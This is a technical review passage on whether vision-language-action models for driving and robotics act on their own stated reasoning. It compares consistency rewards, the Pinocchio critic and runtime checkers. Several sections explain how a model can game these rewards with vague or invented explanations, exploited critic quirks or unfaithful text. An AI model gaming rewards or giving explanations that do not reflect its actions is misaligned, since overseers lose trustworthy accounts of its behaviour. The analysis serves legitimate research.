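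Words describe precise movement poorly. RT-H has about 2,500 phrases, so choosing one conveys at most log₂ 2,500, or 11.3 bits. An action includes six numbers, three for the change in the gripper's position and three for its rotation. Each has 256 possible values, so together they take 48 bits. A robot doesn't need all 48, because nearby values often work equally well. But "move arm forward" could mean a reach of 2 centimetres or 20, and Belkhale and colleagues say that the speed and exact direction have to come from the task and the image.

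They say that more detailed phrases give the action decoder more guidance but are harder to predict. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) gives an example of too little detail. A planner repeatedly sent a robot the command "grasp the screw", but the lower level did not recognize the screw and grasped something else each time. The paper suggests that "move up and left" would probably have worked.

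That command is more useful to the robot, but a person learns less from it about why the robot moved. Adding numbers would increase both effects. A decoder could carry out "Move 4.2 centimetres forward and 1.1 to the left" without a camera, but the sentence is only the action in another notation. A reason could come before the numbers, but the arm would follow the numbers whatever the reason was. Computing the numbers from the reason alone would bring back the original difficulty, because "the cup is about to fall" doesn't include the distance to the cup.

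## Which training signals and checks bring words and actions into line?

A designer can also leave the camera connected to the action decoder and either penalize mismatches between words and actions during training or have a checker reject mismatched actions while the robot is running. In both cases, if a car's text describes going left but its path goes right, the model can remove the mismatch by changing either the text or the path. A reward for matching is the same either way, so which one changes depends on what else constrains the text or the path.

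### Three rewards for one driving model

Alpamayo-R1 first learns by imitation from 700,000 video segments that pair a human driver's path with reasoning text. *Alpamayo-R1* lists contradictions between text and path among the weaknesses of this stage. NVIDIA's researchers therefore added reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model produces a group of complete outputs, each with a text and a path. If output *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ and the group's average is *r̄*, training favours outputs with a high advantage

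*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*.

The reward has three parts. For reasoning quality, a large reasoning model compares the text with a reference text for the scene and gives it 0 to 5 points, depending on whether it describes the right behaviour and causes. This grading model receives a camera image but not the planned path. For consistency, a program translates the path into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The consistency reward is 1 if the movements and the intended behaviour match in both speed and direction, and 0 if they don't or if the text contains no recognizable decision. The third part penalizes distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion.

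The researchers added the rewards one at a time to a version with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Path error (m) | Reasoning score | Consistency | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| Reasoning reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| All three rewards | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

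The reasoning reward alone greatly improved the text, but the path got slightly worse and matched the text less often. If the path had followed the text closely, it should have improved too. One of the paper's examples suggests why they matched less often. At a construction site, the original text described holding a steady speed and lane position, while the text after training described nudging right around the barriers. A path that stays in its lane agrees with the first text and contradicts the second, so if the path doesn't depend on the text, the two become less consistent as the text improves.

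Adding the consistency reward raised consistency from 0.53 to 0.85 and cut the path error from 2.19 to 1.92 metres, while the reasoning score stayed at 4.5. The model therefore seems to have earned this reward mainly by changing its paths, since rewriting good text to fit a bad path would have lowered its reasoning score. In one scene with a stop sign, the model wrote that the car should slow, stop and then accelerate. Before reward training, the car stopped halfway and never moved again. After the training, it completed the sequence.

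The reasoning and consistency scores measure what training rewarded, so they would also rise if the model had learned to exploit quirks of the critic or the matching program. The path error is better evidence because neither of these rewards includes it.

### Full marks without dependence

A lower path error doesn't show that the path depends on the text. At the fallen branch, separate heads that each pick a side at random match only half the time. A consistency reward can raise the match rate to 100% by making both heads always choose left, although neither has access to the other's choice. A model that picks a side at random in its text and then follows the text also matches 100% of the time. Both models get the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor the one whose action depends on its text.

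When a scene allows only one sensible manoeuvre, the two outputs can also come to match because each gets better at predicting the human driver. The consistency reward therefore produces agreement, and any dependence of one output on the other is a by-product. Alpamayo-1.5 may show this, since its path responded to more kinds of edited decision than the released Alpamayo-R1's did, and that model was not trained with reinforcement learning.

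### Did the explanations improve with the driving?

Foutter and colleagues used 200 driving clips to compare Alpamayo checkpoints from before and after reward training. An annotator looked at the camera image and the text from each checkpoint, and judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded which checkpoint's path was closer to the human driver's, sideways and along the road.

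The sideways error fell most reliably in clips where the annotator preferred the new text, but it also fell where both texts misdescribed the scene and where the old text was better. When the two texts were of similar quality, the error along the road fell about equally whether or not they fitted the scene. The old checkpoint had the better paths only in clips where one poor explanation had replaced another.

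Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, and the data don't support a much stronger conclusion. The 200 clips are split into six categories, so some categories contain few clips. The path could also improve while the text stays the same even if the path follows the text, because a car can carry out the same "nudge left" more or less accurately.

### Five checks on one explanation

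The consistency reward of Alpamayo-R1 compares the path only with the behaviour named in the text. A model can pass that check with an invented reason, for example by slowing down as stated for a pedestrian who isn't there. Foutter and colleagues therefore check several links in the chain from the observation *o* through the scene description *z*₁, the justification *z*₂ and the decision *z*₃ to the action *a*. Let *R*(*u*, *v*) be 1 if *v* is consistent with *u* in meaning, and 0 otherwise. An explanation passes if

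*F* = *R*(*o*, *z*₁) · *R*(*z*₁, *z*₂) · *R*(*z*₂, *z*₃) · *R*(*z*₃, *a*) · *R*(*z*₂, *a*)

equals 1. The last factor compares the justification directly with the path. It catches a model whose path fits the short decision but not the reason given for it.

They sketch a proof that passing is necessary for faithfulness in their interventional sense, which requires the model to be a strict chain, with each step generated from the one before it. The proof assumes a judge that never errs. Each neighbouring pair in the chain is consistent because one step is generated from the other. The justification can affect the path only through the decision, so everything in the path must trace back through the decision to the justification, and the justification and path are therefore consistent too. All five factors are then 1. Passing is not sufficient for faithfulness, because a model can write a flawless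 explanation and still compute its path directly from the image.

The proof also assumes that each step follows from the previous one according to the words' ordinary meaning. If "turn right" always produced a left turn in a strict chain, the action would depend entirely on the words, yet *F* would be 0. Failing the test therefore rules out only a chain that uses words with their usual meanings.

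### Pinocchio

No perfect judge exists, so Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates the probability *c*(*u*, *v*) that a pair is consistent. Its 40,000 training records are split equally among four types: annotations by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a driving model's outputs, records in which one part came from a different scene, and records in which Gemini inserted a subtle contradiction. Gemini then labelled every pair.

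On 100 records that four people also labelled, Gemini's labels matched the majority's in 87 to 95% of cases, excluding ties and depending on the pair. The people agreed least about whether the scene description fitted the image. For the second pair, Gemini was instructed to compare the justification with the image and ignore the scene description, so these labels don't test the link between *z*₁ and *z*₂ that the definition requires. On 250 new records, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which gives consistent and inconsistent pairs equal weight, was 0.87.

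The driving model's reward, apart from a term for correct formatting, was

reward = −ADE(path, human path) + Σ log *c*(*u*, *v*).

Because of the logarithm, a single pair with a low probability lowers the sum sharply. If each of the five pairs has a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.53, but it falls to −5.03 if one pair's probability drops to 0.01.

Foutter and colleagues trained the same starting model with five different rewards and tested the results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. They used Gemini to judge consistency. The last two columns show how often the path fitted the decision and the justification.

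| Reward | Path error (m) | All pairs consistent (%) | Decision and path (%) | Justification and path (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7 | 60.1 | 43.2 |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 | 43.4 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| Match with a reference, scored by a general judge | 4.28 | 57.5 | 78.3 | 64.8 |
| Own text makes the path more probable | 5.55 | 25.0 | 51.6 | 38.0 |
| Own text favours the path more than swapped text does | 4.20 | 43.9 | 73.4 | 58.3 |
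| Pinocchio and path accuracy | 4.32 | 61.4 | 82.5 | 71.1 |

Across all pairs, faithfulness was 61.4% with Pinocchio, 57.5% with the general judge and 43.4% with path accuracy. The paper reports these differences as gains of 4% and 18%, but they are percentage points. On scenes from the United States, where the training data came from, Pinocchio's lead over the general judge was 2.4 points. Part of that lead may reflect Gemini's particular standards, because Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the final test.

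Rewarding only path accuracy raised consistency by 15.7 points, even though this reward does not depend on the text. The original model probably often produced a bad path with sensible text, so improving the path brought the two closer. The same may have happened with DualVLA.

With Pinocchio, the model can raise its reward by changing either output. The pairs that involve the image keep the text consistent with the scene, and the path term keeps the action close to the human driver's. The path error was about 4% higher than with the path reward alone, so training for agreement seems to have made the path slightly less accurate. The model could also have increased agreement by making its text less specific. Under Gemini's instructions, a justification counts as consistent with the path if it is too vague to make any claim about movement, and a critic trained on those labels would probably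 reward vagueness too. The matching program for Alpamayo-R1 avoids this problem by giving 0 to a text with no clear decision.

### Rewarding dependence directly

The fourth and fifth rows of the table come from rewards that aim at dependence, not agreement. Before rescaling, the fourth row's reward is

log *p*(path | image, text) − log *p*(path | image),

which is positive if the text makes the model's own path more probable. The fifth row's reward compares the path's probability given the model's own text with its average probability given five texts that support other manoeuvres. A path that ignores the text would score zero on both.

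Neither reward made words and actions agree more often than the path reward did, and the fourth row's model was less consistent than one with no reward training. A plausible reason is that a text can make a path more probable by identifying it in any way, even through phrasing unrelated to the text's meaning, like the templates in e-SNLI. The model can also earn the fourth row's reward by making its path improbable when the text is missing, which never happens in use. Foutter and colleagues measured these models' path error and consistency, but not how far editing the text moves their paths, so the rewards may also have failed to make the paths depend more on the text.

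### Hazards added to the image

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations. They had Gemini edit 66 German scenes to add a hazard to each, such as a fire on the road, a car driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. Gemini then compared each model's text and path with what the same model had produced for the original scene. A model succeeded overall only if its text and path both responded in a way that fit the hazard and each other.

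The model trained with Pinocchio succeeded in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6%, which the paper reports as 1.6 times the responsiveness of a leading model. These percentages represent only five scenes and three, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference is clearer for the path alone, which responded appropriately in 31.8% of scenes with the Pinocchio-trained model and 15.4% with Alpamayo-1.5. The text did so in 18.2% and 16.9%. Because the Pinocchio-trained model's path responded to hazards more often than its text did, the text cannot account for the path's response in some scenes. Painting in an object, like erasing one, changes the input to both outputs, so the test cannot show whether the path depended on the text.

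### Rewarding a one-word summary of the path

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkDrive*, use a much simpler reward for driving through roadworks. Their model writes its reasoning, then one of five labels ("go straight", "steer left", "steer right" and a sharp version of each turn), then a path of 15 points. A program computes how much the path bends:

bend = average of sin(angle between successive segments).

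An average turn of less than 0.03 radians (about 1.7 degrees) per step in either direction counts as straight, and 0.08 radians or more counts as sharp. The reward is 1 if the label matches, 0.5 if only the sharpness is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The only other part of the reward is a format check.

| Training | Path error (pixels) | End-point error (pixels) | Collisions (%) | Label matches path (%) |
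|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 12.10 | 42.34 | 14.66 | – |
| With reasoning | 11.87 | 41.47 | 12.34 | – |
| With reasoning and label | 11.01 | 38.35 | 11.49 | 80.2 |
| With the consistency reward | 10.68 | 35.87 | 7.03 | 100.0 |

The 100.0% match shows that the model learned to earn its reward. The improvement in the path is more surprising, because the reward never compares the path with the human driver's. That improvement came from the far end of the path, while the average error over the first ten points rose slightly, from 3.52 to 3.64 pixels.

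Rewarding agreement can improve accuracy even if the outputs don't depend on each other. Suppose the label and the path each pick the correct one of two directions 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so they are right 94% of the time when they agree, and rewarding agreement mostly rewards correct outputs. This advantage shrinks if the label and the path tend to make the same mistakes.

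The model can earn the reward by changing either output. Before reward training, most mismatches paired a label for a turn with a straight path. The model could fix these by bending the path or by writing "go straight" more often, and it would earn the full reward if it always wrote "go straight" and planned a straight path. The lower collision rate suggests that it did something more useful, but comparing how often each label appeared before and after training would help show whether it did.

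This reward does not depend on the reasoning text, so the model would get the same reward if its reasoning cited a cone that was not there. Jiang and colleagues conclude that agreement between reasoning and planning can substitute for a reward on the path itself, but they rewarded agreement between the path and a short description of its shape.

### A possible cost in causal knowledge

A consistency reward may also teach a model to write only explanations that fit ordinary driving. *CausalDriveBench* suggests this could be why some driving models answer causal questions much worse than the general models they came from. Its 7,285 questions include which objects affect the car's behaviour and whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red.

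| Driving model | What reward training scored | Accuracy (%) | Comparison model (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Reasoning, consistency and path | 36.9 | 70.6 | −33.7 |
| RecogDrive | Path only, with the language model frozen | 54.3 | 62.9 | −8.7 |
| OpenREAD | Answers and path, separately | 63.8 | 66.0 | −2.3 |

The proposed explanation is that a consistency reward penalizes reasoning that doesn't support the planned path. Because most planned paths are routine, the model gets less practice reasoning about alternatives. OpenREAD's reward for correct answers doesn't depend on its planned path, so it keeps getting that practice.

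The evidence for this comes from three models that also differ in their backbones, training data and other rewards. The benchmark's main text presents reward design as the explanation, but its appendix calls the mechanism a hypothesis and says that nobody retrained a model with a different reward. The comparison models are not always exact matches either. For example, RecogDrive started from InternVL3, but the benchmark compares it with InternVL-3.5.

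Alpamayo-1.5 also scored below the 45.8% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with the form of its answers. On one kind of question, where the correct answer is often "no", it scored 66.4%, compared with 28.9% for the general model. The paper attributes this pattern to a habit of answering "no". Long training on short driving texts could produce such a habit with any reward. Testing the Alpamayo checkpoints from before and after reward training on the same questions would show how much of the loss occurred during that stage, and repeating the training without the consistency reward would show how much of it that reward caused.

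### One scene, several instructions

Changing the training data can make actions depend on words, whereas a consistency reward only permits that dependence. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs one driving scene with several instructions and a different action for each, as *CAST* does for robots. If four manoeuvres are equally common for an image, a decoder that ignores the instruction has to guess among them, which adds two bits of loss on every example. It can avoid this loss only by using the instruction. The designer therefore ensures that every scene rewards the decoder for using the words, which the training data did only by accident in the fallen-branch example.

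The data supply the instruction, so the model can't reduce its loss by rewriting the words and has to change the action instead. This makes the action both depend on the instruction and agree with it, at least for the kinds of instruction in the data.

The method is harder to extend from instructions to reasons. The same image can be paired with "turn left" or "keep straight", because a driver could do either, but "a pedestrian is crossing" and "the road is clear" can't both be true of it. A model trained on varied instructions may therefore learn to follow the decision in its text and ignore the reason. Whether it follows decisions it wrote itself depends on whether its own text resembles the training instructions and reaches the action decoder by the same route.

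*CausalDriveBench* offers a weak hint of this limit. When a prompt described a change to the scene instead of giving an instruction, SimLingo planned essentially the same path as before in 80.4% of 1,000 cases. But SimLingo drove poorly in these scenes even without a change, with an average path error of 4.65 metres compared with 0.68 for the best model, so the unfamiliar camera images or prompts may explain the result.

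### Checking actions before the robot moves

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, check a trained model's actions at run time without changing the model. Their robot model, built on π0, writes a list of subtasks and names the next one, such as picking up a can of soup. On familiar tasks its plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movement, for example when the arm grasped the cream cheese instead.

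After each new plan, the model proposes ten action sequences. A simulator runs each one to the point where the model would next write text. GPT-4o then receives the episode's first image, the predicted final image and the plan, and checks whether the outcome fulfils the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

With this check, the robot succeeded in 94 to 97% of familiar long tasks. Other tasks combined familiar skills in new ways, such as putting objects A and C in a basket after training on A with B and on C alone. On these, going from one candidate to ten raised success by 15%. When the camera position and background changed, success was only 45%, but still over 17% better than the next-best method.

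More candidates help only if some of them are good. If each one fulfils the plan with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *K* does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

If each candidate independently has probability *p* of being good, the chance that at least one of ten is good is 97% for *p* = 0.3 but only 10% for *p* = 0.01. Mistakes by the judge reduce the benefit further. If one candidate in ten is good, and the judge accepts 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones, half of the candidates it accepts are bad. Wu and colleagues report that the judge can make mistakes when objects hide one another or when the result depends on fine contact between gripper and object.

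The check makes the executed action depend on the words even if the model that proposes the actions ignores them. If an experimenter changed "soup" to "butter" in the plan, the judge would accept different candidates, and the arm would reach for the butter whenever one of the ten candidate actions was to do that. The plan is fixed before the check begins, so only the action can change to fix a mismatch. A checker that kept the action and searched for a text to fit it would score equally well on agreement, but the text would not influence the action.

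Errors in the plan carry over to the action, as with any tight coupling. If the plan were wrong, the check would reject a correct movement.

The check took 347 milliseconds with ten candidates, and the time grows in proportion to their number, mostly because of the calls to GPT-4o. All the tests were in simulation, where copies of the simulated world could predict each outcome with high accuracy. A physical robot would need a learned model or a digital replica of its surroundings to predict outcomes, and prediction errors would lead to errors in its choice.

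The plans in this system contain no reasons. Even if they did, comparing outcomes couldn't test them, because "pick up the soup because the user asked for it" and "pick up the soup because it is nearest" lead to the same final image. The judge would accept the same movement for both.
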